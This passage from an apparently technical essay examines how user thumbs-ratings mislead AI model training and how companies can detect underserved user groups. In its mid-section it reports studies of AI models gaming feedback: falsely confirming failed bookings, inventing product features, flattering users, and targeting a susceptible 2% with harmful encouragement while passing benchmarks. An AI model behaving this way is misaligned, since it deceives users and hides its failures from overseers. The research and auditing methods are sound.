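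Researchers, answer keys or automated measures identified the differences in all these experiments. The people who would receive the worse answers didn't rate them, so the experiments don't show whether those users would have given a thumbs-down.

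## Failures that the affected users rate highly

Breaking ratings down by segment can expose a badly served group only if its members notice that their answers are bad. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells 3% of its users that a symptom is harmless. They are relieved, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of other users. Even a breakdown that isolates this group makes it look better served than the rest. If the company corrects the advice and the group's positive rate drops to 60%, the pooled average falls by 0.9 points, so the correction looks like a loss in an A/B test. It looks even worse in the group's own ratings, where the positive rate falls by 30 points.

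Sorting ratings into groups does not show whether the ratings are right. A company needs other evidence to check them, and which kind depends on why the users were pleased.

Sometimes users can't see the error. A person who asks an assistant to book a flight may believe its confirmation even though the booking failed. Sometimes the harm comes later, as when someone takes confident advice to leave a job and runs out of money months afterwards. Agreement is also pleasant, so a user who describes a quarrel and hears that the other person was at fault may enjoy the answer without ever learning whether it was fair. Williams and colleagues name all three as sources of misleading feedback, along with users who deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

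### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 paper cited earlier for Claude's positive rates, is mainly about disempowerment. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it moves users towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what users truly value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm, on a scale from none to severe.

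| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

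The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. In a validation check, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human label, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

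The researchers applied the same grading to the separate set of rated conversations described earlier. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher positive rate than the 79.8% baseline for the whole set. This pattern was consistent across domains, so breaking the ratings down by topic would not have exposed a problem.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The positive rate was again above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted on distorted judgement or taken on value judgements that were not their own.

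Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers detected the harm. They counted an action only if the user regretted it and connected it to the assistant's influence, so a low rating was almost guaranteed. They recognised adopted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who say such things are likely to give a thumbs-up. The ratings therefore mostly reflect whether users had noticed a problem. In one cluster of about 50 conversations, people had acted on false beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still held those beliefs.

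The finding about disempowerment potential doesn't depend on regret in this way, but timing could account for part of it. Both the positive rate and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the period, so a disproportionate share of the flagged conversations came from months with high ratings. No month's positive rate exceeded 83.7%, so timing could explain at most about 4 points of the gap. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect. The researchers also note that they can't tell how the same users would have rated a less validating answer.

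Conversations of this kind may be overrepresented in rating data. Adopted false beliefs appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, but in 0.048% of all conversations in the December sample. The researchers warn against directly comparing the two datasets, which also cover different months. But if even part of this twentyfold gap is real, a company that trains on thumbs ratings is using data in which these conversations are more common than in ordinary use, and mostly labeled positive.

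Anthropic's preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not correct the problem. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answer. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of selected answers that were disempowering.

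### A policy that singled out 2% of users

The ratings of Claude show what some users reward, but not what a policy learns from such ratings. Williams and colleagues studied this in 2024 using language models as simulated users, which talked with the policy, Llama 3 8B, and then rated its answers. The team trained the policy with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle with the new policy.

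The simulations covered all three causes of misleading ratings. In one, a booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. In the other two, users wanted support for a destructive urge or a political opinion. Within a few rounds, the policy learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to leave out the risks of harmful choices, and to encourage violence and drug use.

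Most users probably would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so the team repeated the experiment on destructive urges with a population in which only 2% of users did and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The policy learned to encourage the 2% and still advised everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the users' background descriptions no longer said that they were gullible.

A group that makes up 2% of users barely affects the average rating, but training can change how the policy responds to that group without anyone noticing a change in the average. Each rating changes how the policy answers similar conversations. If the text of a conversation shows which group the user is in, the policy can learn responses that the 2% rate highly without lowering its ratings from other users.

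The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the benchmarks rarely contain the cues that trigger its harmful answers. Reading its reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check either. When the team let a similar policy reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

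Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, which made the policy look safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. With the filter, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. In some settings, the policy learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

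The team had instructed some simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect training but not how often real people give them. The models were also small by today's standards, though Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update the following year and the ratings of Claude both made the general concern more credible. But neither shows that a deployed assistant has learned to treat a susceptible minority differently, and no company appears to have reported testing for this.

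### How people rate agreement

Experiments with real people can separate the effect of agreement from the effects of topic and timing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and then read an AI answer that sided with either the poster or the readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the supportive AI.

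| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People discussing their own conflicts gave the supportive and critical AIs quality ratings that differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* under the same title. Telling people that the answer came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

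The team had instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the differences reflect users' dislike of condemnation as well as their liking for support. Nobody had independently judged the participants' own conflicts, so some of the people the AI supported may have been right and their confidence justified.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with one given no special instructions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed back against the model's answers. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

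In two studies of about 200 people each, every participant then used one version. Participants in one study discussed policy questions such as a four-day week, and those in the other got feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that an ordinary model is already agreeable enough to please most people, so a company would lose approval by making it more objective but gain little by making it more flattering. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, the studies could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

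In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. A rating of overall satisfaction would combine feeling understood with the usefulness of the advice.

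Users can recognize sycophancy when asked about it specifically. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports experiments in which people rated chatbots on sycophancy, including uncritical agreement. They rated the more sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a more sycophantic bot would exceed one of a less sycophantic bot about 95% of the time. The researchers had designed the bots to differ, so milder flattery would be harder to spot. Still, a company could ask a sample of users such a question to check whether a version that scores higher on satisfaction also agrees too readily.

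### When the user is right

A high rating for a compliant answer can also be correct. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of an overwhelmed person with a report due who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the person to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the person. The researchers class the first answer as supporting disempowerment, but Anthropic's preference model scored it much higher than the second (0.84 against −0.14). Many people would also prefer the first answer. The researchers distinguish deference from disempowerment, and say that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

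Potential harm is also far more common than detected harm. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed that the user had taken an action they regretted. These figures are lower bounds, because people rarely return to a conversation to report that the advice went wrong. They are still a reason not to treat the 8% in relationships and lifestyle as a rate of actual harm. Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, whichever version had given the feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who said its validation had improved their mental health, and others who found its praise meaningless because it approved of everything.

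How much weight a rating deserves depends on what the user knows and who bears the consequences. The person who hasn't eaten knows the relevant facts and loses little by ignoring the advice. Someone who doesn't know their booking failed is rating the assistant as if it had succeeded. In a quarrel, a partner or friend bears some of the consequences but gives no rating, so even a fully informed user's approval doesn't reflect the effect on that other person.

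### Ratings after the outcome is known

If users misjudge an answer because they can't yet see its results, a company can show them the results before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference as one between two expectations:

immediate rating: E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight rating: E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from a model of the world

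Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and *U* is how well things turn out for the user. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one −1. If a chatbot makes the customer 90% sure that an unsuitable television is suitable, the immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the true value is −1. The chatbot can raise the immediate value by changing what the customer believes, but this doesn't change the true value, because the world model doesn't receive the chatbot's claims as input.

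In one experiment, researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcome of each purchase and supplied the ratings. Only the assistant had access to the features of the three products on offer. When the ratings were given immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, and one model falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When the ratings were given in hindsight, after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

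Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two kinds of assistant. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 5 after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored each participant's benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on price.

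| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what an ordinary A/B test would measure. The gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. If it were real, a company would need about 6,200 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it did detect the gap, the company would release the version that leaves customers worse off. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how much the customer benefited.

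This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when the facts are clear and arrive quickly. In the experiment, each shopper had a definite requirement and learned within minutes whether the product met it. A language model produced the training ratings, so the study does not show how well real customers' later ratings would work for training. The benefit also seems smaller for sycophancy than for hidden errors. On a general benchmark, hindsight training raised the average hallucination score from 0.44 to 0.50, where higher is better, but lowered measured sycophancy only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

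A company can simulate outcomes or wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the assistant no reason to deceive, since the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant tells the user. But the mistakes can still reward bad advice, such as recommending a drug that the simulator wrongly treats as safe. Waiting avoids this problem, though fewer people will answer a question about last week's conversation, and those who have stopped using the product may not see the question. Follow-up questions therefore suit bookings, purchases and code better than open-ended advice.

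Even a perfect response rate would not help with users who never discover the error. Someone who still believes in a conspiracy a month later will probably give the same thumbs-up as before. To catch these errors, a company needs a measure that doesn't depend on the user's approval. Cheng and colleagues built one from 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The 11 models they tested sided with the author in 51% of cases on average. Reddit readers can be wrong too, but the author's satisfaction doesn't affect the score.

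## Finding failing groups in rating data

Breaking down the pooled average by group can reveal failures, but only those that users have noticed. It is easiest to start with groups the company can already identify, such as those defined by language, country or type of task.

### Groups the company can name

A useful report gives each group's positive rate together with its number of ratings, its response rate and a 95% interval. With invented figures for three languages, it might look like this:

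| Language | Answers | Ratings | Response rate | Positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1.0% | 95% | 94.5–95.4% |
| Swahili | 20,000 | 60 | 0.3% | 85% | 74–92% |
| Icelandic | 1,200 | 12 | 1.0% | 100% | 76–100% |

The whole Swahili interval lies below the pooled average of 94.9%, so the gap is probably real. The low response rate is a second warning, since people who have given up on an assistant also stop rating it. All twelve Icelandic ratings were thumbs-up, but twelve are too few to rule out a true rate of 80%.

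These are Wilson intervals, which *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) also uses for the accuracy of language models on small sets of questions. The textbook formula would give Icelandic an interval of zero width because it estimates zero noise for a group with no thumbs-down. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) recommends switching to Bayesian intervals when a group is too small for large-sample formulas.

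To tell a group's positive rate *p*₁ from a normal rate *p*₀, a company needs about this many of the group's ratings:

*n* = [(1.96 · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detection. For a group at 85% when the normal rate is 95%, *n* is 53. If the group makes up 2% of users and they rate 1% of answers, collecting 53 ratings from them takes 53 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 265,000 interactions across all users. A group at 90% would need 185 ratings, or 925,000 interactions. The formula underestimates *n* for the group at 85%, where an exact calculation gives 67 instead of 53, because it treats the number of thumbs-down as continuous when a group at the normal rate would give only two or three in 53 ratings.

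Large providers have enough data to study a group that supplies 2% of ratings. *Who's in Charge?* drew on 42,857 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 alone, so such a group would have supplied about 860. Providers of smaller products would struggle to collect enough ratings, as would a large provider studying a narrower group, such as Swahili speakers asking about medicines.

Unrated conversations can add data. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to find users who correct the assistant, rephrase, repeat a request or give up. If such a detector could classify every conversation, the 2% group would need only a few thousand interactions. But a detector that recognises frustration better in English than in Swahili would make Swahili speakers look more satisfied than they are.

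### Testing a hundred groups

If a company tests 100 groups at the 5% level and all of them are fine, it should still expect about five false alarms, roughly half for groups that look unusually bad and half for groups that look unusually good. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each group's test uses a level of 0.05%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.48, and telling 85% from 95% takes 112 ratings instead of 53. Collecting that many from the 2% group takes 560,000 interactions.

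The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The company sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with *q*/100, the second with 2*q*/100, and so on. It then flags every group up to the last one that passes. With *q* = 10%, the tenth-smallest p-value passes if it is at most 1%. On average, no more than about 10% of the flagged groups should be false alarms. This suits the task better because a false alarm only means someone spends a few hours reading transcripts, while a missed group keeps getting bad answers.

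*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out that neither correction changes the estimates. Among 100 groups, the one that looks worst usually scored low partly because of bad luck, so it will tend to improve next month even if the company does nothing.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling does change the estimates. It combines each group's own rate with the overall rate:

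estimate = *w* · (group's rate) + (1 − *w*) · (overall rate), with *w* = *A* / (*A* + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the group's rate due to chance, and *A* is the variance of the true rates across groups. A group with few ratings has a large σ² and a small *w*, so its estimate depends mostly on the overall rate.

Suppose the overall rate is 95% and true group rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 points, so their variance, *A*, is 0.0016. A group gives 20 ratings, of which 16 (80%) are positive. The chance variance of 20 ratings at the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.05 / 20, or about 0.0024, so *w*, the weight on the group's own rate, is 0.40 and the estimate is 89%. With 500 ratings at 80%, *w* would be 0.94 and the estimate 81%. The calculation is equivalent to adding about 30 imaginary ratings at the overall rate to each group's data.

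Now suppose the company investigates any group below 85%. For groups with 20 ratings, the two kinds of estimate perform very differently:

| True rate of the group | Chance of an alarm, own rate | Chance of an alarm, pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (healthy) | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 80% (failing) | 59% | 20% |

Pooling nearly eliminates false alarms, but it hides most real failures. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains that pooling can reduce average error while increasing the error for a group far from the centre. In this example, it increases the expected squared error for any group whose true rate is more than about 13 points below the overall rate, and those are the groups the company most wants to find.

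Fogliato and colleagues tested a version of pooling that replaces the overall rate with a prediction from the group's characteristics. Across several benchmarks, it reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with using each group's own rate. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower and usually still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. This is good evidence for using pooling to estimate many groups at once, but an average error over all groups doesn't show much about the worst group.

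*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) notes that most pooling methods use a single variance term, *A*, to control how strongly they pull every group's estimate towards the centre. If 99 groups are nearly identical, the method estimates a small *A* and pulls the one failing group as hard as the rest, which can hide the failure. A company can reduce this risk by reporting each group's own rate alongside its pooled estimate. A group that looks bad on its own rate but ordinary after pooling needs more data, which the company could get by asking more of the group's members for ratings.

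### Groups nobody has named

Sometimes the failing group doesn't match any category that the company records. Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a set of examples that has an error above the average by some margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret.

One way to find failing groups is to test combinations of recorded traits. With ten traits of five values each, there are 50 single groups, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples, so testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 800 false alarms. SliceTeller, a tool that *CASPER* (2026) describes, searches for frequent combinations and prunes the redundant ones. It can only find groups that the recorded traits describe, a limit *BehaviorBox* (2025) also notes for early methods of this kind.

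Other methods use the content of the examples. They convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, and look for clusters with many errors. Domino, which CASPER also describes, then matches each cluster to the phrase that fits it best. Users often have to choose the number of clusters by rule of thumb, although *CB-SLICE* (2026) finds that this choice strongly affects the quality of the resulting groups.

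Clustering can also discard requests from the people the company is looking for. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, clustered 5,000 requests by topic with a common algorithm that labels isolated points as noise. The algorithm found 18 clusters and discarded 2,442 requests, or 49%. Unusual requests are the most likely to be discarded, and a small group with unusual needs may make many of them. Clustering by topic also separates members of the same group who ask about different things.

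Clusters can be useful even without ratings. *Taxi* (2026) reports five cases in which clustering the steps of AI agents in production revealed problems that outcome labels had missed. In one, a tool wrongly reported "no matches found" for a certain type of search pattern. Each error looked like an ordinary failed search until the cluster showed how frequent and similar the errors were. These five cases are selected successes, though, and don't show how many harmless clusters someone would have to read to find a harmful one.

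People can help by confirming what a cluster has in common. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chose which errors an annotator should check. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, it needed only 2–10% of the available labels to reach competitive accuracy. But people had already defined these groups, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could find an unknown one.

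However the company finds a slice, it should confirm it on data it did not use in the search. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a procedure for this called JANUS. It creates decoys by shuffling the labels that mark which examples belong to a slice, then measures how large a difference in error rates the decoys show by chance. A real slice that passes this threshold must then show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on fresh examples.

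On 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS and Benjamini-Hochberg with the same check on fresh examples confirmed the same six patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still reported a pattern in 2.6–8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4–1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg, so Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice. Small samples were a larger problem because they rarely revealed moderate differences. In simulations of the 160-question audit, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point gap only 3.3% of the time, and the gap had to reach about 36 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no group is failing.

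All methods for finding errors need a judgment of every example, but most conversations have no rating. A company can use a model to predict the missing ratings, but it may then find a group of conversations where the predictions are wrong rather than one where the assistant is.

### Disagreement among raters

Suppose users split evenly between two answers. They may all be choosing at random, or half may firmly prefer each answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous, one-off votes can tell these situations apart. Asking the same people twice can:

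τ = 2 · (chance that two different people disagree − chance that one person gives two different votes)

If everyone chooses at random, two people disagree 50% of the time, one person asked twice changes their vote 50% of the time, and τ is 0. With two equal, firm camps, two people still disagree half the time, but nobody changes their vote, so τ is 1. If members of each camp choose their favourite 80% of the time, two people disagree 50% of the time, one person changes their vote 32% of the time, and τ is 0.36. τ does not measure how many people pick a side only because the form requires one, but adding a "no preference" button does.

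The proof assumes that the second vote depends on the person's taste and not on the first vote. If people remember their first vote and repeat it to be consistent, random choices would look like firm preferences. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. In practice, a company would need a paid panel, because ordinary users almost never rate the same answer twice. Even then, the result would show only that camps exist, so the company would still have to find out who belongs to them.

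*TASTE* (2026), which collects designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, checks the rankings for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If five people ranked four designs at random, a cycle would appear 21% of the time. An unusual number of cycles can point to factions, but the test misses the simplest kind of faction. If three people share one ranking and two hold the exact reverse, the majority preference always matches the ranking shared by the three, so no cycle appears.

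### Correcting the average

The correction described earlier, which weights each group's positive rate by its share of use, is called post-stratification. Inverse-probability weighting weights individual ratings instead. If the users in a group rate one answer in 100, each of their ratings counts as 100. Suppose programmers receive 9,000 answers, rate 90 and like 81, while patients receive 1,000, rate 50 and like 20. The raw positive rate is 72%. Post-stratification gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result, (81 × 100 + 20 × 20) / 10,000 = 85%.

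The two methods give the same result when the company estimates response rates from the same groups. Inverse weighting is more flexible, because a model can estimate each user's chance of rating from many traits at once. But its estimates are noisier, because a rating from someone with a 0.1% chance of rating counts as 1,000 ratings.

Neither method fixes the problem noted earlier, that satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same group may not be equally likely to rate. If satisfied users rate a share *r*₊ of their answers and dissatisfied users a share *r*₋, the group's own rate is wrong before any weighting begins:

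observed odds = true odds · *r*₊ / *r*₋

In a group where 80% of members are satisfied, 92% of ratings will be positive if dissatisfied members rate a third as often as satisfied members, but only 57% will be positive if they rate three times as often.

Ratings alone can't show whether most of a group is satisfied or its dissatisfied users rate less often. Suppose 0.8% of a group's answers get a thumbs-up and 0.2% get a thumbs-down. That fits a group in which 80% of users are satisfied and everyone rates 1% of answers. It also fits a group in which half are satisfied and rate 1.6% of answers, while the other half rate 0.4%. The two observed percentages depend on three unknowns, which are the share of users who are satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate.

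Morandi and Viswanathan measured the error that can arise when users rate bad answers more often than good ones. They took answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted 62.5% as good, and simulated users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when the answer was bad. The raw positive rate was 26%, and inverse weighting by topic raised it only to 38%. When the chance of leaving a rating depended only on topic, inverse weighting gave almost exactly the right rate.

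They got closer, to 55%, by building into the model the assumption that users give a thumbs-up to about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. They argue that any company can read such figures off its dashboard, but a dashboard shows the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which depends on the assistant's quality as well as on users' willingness to rate. The assumed 7% was also the exact middle of the range from which the simulation drew its response rates. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the method was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average.

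*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) starts from what the ratings establish without any assumptions. If 1% of users respond and 95% of those responses are positive, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from about 1% to 99.95%, because the 99% who didn't respond could all be unhappy or all be happy.

Having a language model read every conversation, including those without ratings, can narrow the range. Suppose the model judges 90% of the users who gave a thumbs-up to be satisfied, 30% of those who gave a thumbs-down, and 75% of those who gave no rating. If a share *q* of the users who gave no rating are actually satisfied, then 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.75, so *q* is 75%. The model's judgments can be inaccurate, as long as they are inaccurate in the same way for users who rate and users who don't.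 In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, such judgments narrowed the range by about 89%.

The assumption fails if, among equally dissatisfied users, those who complain in writing are also more likely to press thumbs-down. The model would then detect dissatisfaction more easily in users who rate than in silent ones, and would overestimate how satisfied the silent users are. A company can avoid the assumption by paying a random sample of users to rate, as Airbnb did with coupons, though some will still decline.

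### Choosing a set of models

A company that compares several models usually ranks them by one score. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, examine an alternative from voting theory. A lottery gives each model a probability, and each user gets a model at random according to those probabilities. A maximal lottery is one that no single model and no other lottery beats more than half the time. Formally, it is the *p* that maximises

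min over *q* of *p*ᵀ*Mq*

where *q* is any rival lottery and *M*_*ij* is the share of comparisons that model *i* wins against model *j*, minus the share it loses. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%. If three models beat each other in a circle by equal margins, as in rock-paper-scissors, each gets a third. Adding near-copies of a model doesn't change the chances of the others, which can happen in a Bradley-Terry ranking.

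Maximal lotteries can still hide a failing group. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to both rivals 80% of the time. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each 80% of the time. If 51% of users speak English, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and the lottery gives it a probability of 100%, even though Spanish speakers usually prefer model 3 to it. If the English share is 45%, model 1's probability drops to 48%.

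The team therefore proposes robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result in any group. In this example, the robust lottery gives model 1 a probability of two-thirds and model 2 one-third. Its worst win rate is 40% in both groups, instead of 50% for English speakers and 20% for Spanish speakers. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread probability over four models. The robust lottery did better in the worst-served language group on votes the team had set aside, and modestly worse in the best-served groups.

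If a company knows which language a user writes in, it is simpler to choose a model separately for each language. The robust lottery makes more sense when the company can't recognise a user's group in the conversation. Computing the lottery still requires votes sorted by group, and noise in a small group's votes can make that group look like the worst case. The lottery also compares models only with each other, so all of them could be failing the same people.

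### Benchmarks built from complaints

Complaints can also become test questions. For UXBench, Hong and colleagues collected 4,900 requests whose original answers users had reacted to badly and 500 conversations that ended in a complaint. New models answer these, and a judge model trained on about 17,000 real likes and dislikes classifies each answer as good or bad. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave answers rated good on 57.1% of the failed requests. A set of models averaged 46%, compared with 69–84% on three ordinary benchmarks with the same judge, so these requests leave far more room to measure improvement.

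The best score in the complaint conversations was only 12.8%, which is suspiciously low. When Hong and colleagues tested the judge against real reactions, it wrongly approved 28% of the bad answers. At that error rate, even a model that never gave a good answer should score about 28%. The judge evidently behaves differently after a complaint, possibly because it counts the user's earlier anger against the new reply.

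The judge may also reward tone over substance. Successful answers tended to open directly, for example by admitting that the user was right. Across the replies to complaints, 46% mainly apologised, 29% mainly agreed with the user and 4% went straight to a correction. A model could improve its score by learning to soothe people. The benchmark contains only failures that users showed in some way, in Chinese, among people who had agreed to share their logs, so it has no test questions from groups that leave silently.

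### Checks against correctness and task completion

Finding the remaining errors requires evidence that doesn't depend on users' opinions. Petrova and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in HUMAINE, by human preference, but 13th on HELM, a set of standard tests of language models. They also cite research in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers. The gap in rank shows that one measure can't replace the other, but it doesn't prove that people preferred wrong answers, because HELM's questions are harder than those most people chose to ask.

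To check a group, a company can draw its conversations at random, whether or not users rated them, and have reviewers judge whether the answers were correct. Where the task has a visible result, software can check whether the booking exists or the code passes its tests. Comparing the outcome with the group's ratings separates several kinds of problem:

| | Correctness as high as elsewhere | Correctness lower than elsewhere |
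|---|---|---|
| Ratings as high as elsewhere | No sign of failure | Errors that users don't notice |
| Ratings lower than elsewhere | Different tastes, poor tone or stricter raters | Errors that users notice |

This check needs far less traffic than ratings do, because a reviewer judges every conversation while users rate only one in 100. By the formula above, 53 reviewed conversations are enough to tell a group with 85% correct answers from a normal rate of 95%. The group that makes up 2% of traffic would supply 53 conversations to review after 2,650 interactions, but would need 265,000 to supply 53 ratings.

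Reviewers have to be competent in the group's language and subject. If the reviewer is an AI model, the company should compare its verdicts with human experts' verdicts separately for each group. A reviewer built on the same model as the assistant may be equally weak in Swahili and approve the assistant's mistakes.

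## What a reward model learns from pooled ratings, and the alternatives

Suppose users ask a coding assistant how to sort a list. It can give a single line of code (answer A) or the same line with an explanation (answer B). Experts make up 60% of users. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 1.0 to them and B is worth 0.8, because they have to skip past the explanation. The other 40% are beginners. A is worth 0 to them and B is worth 1.0.

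| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who prefer it | 60% | 40% |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Thumbs-up, if users give one above 0.7 | 60% | 100% |

A reward model trained on comparisons between A and B would reward the assistant for leaving out the explanation, although users get more value from B on average. Thumbs ratings favour B here, but only because of how good an answer has to be before users give it a thumbs-up. If they gave one only to answers worth more than 0.9, A would get a thumbs-up from 60% of users and B from 40%.

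### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

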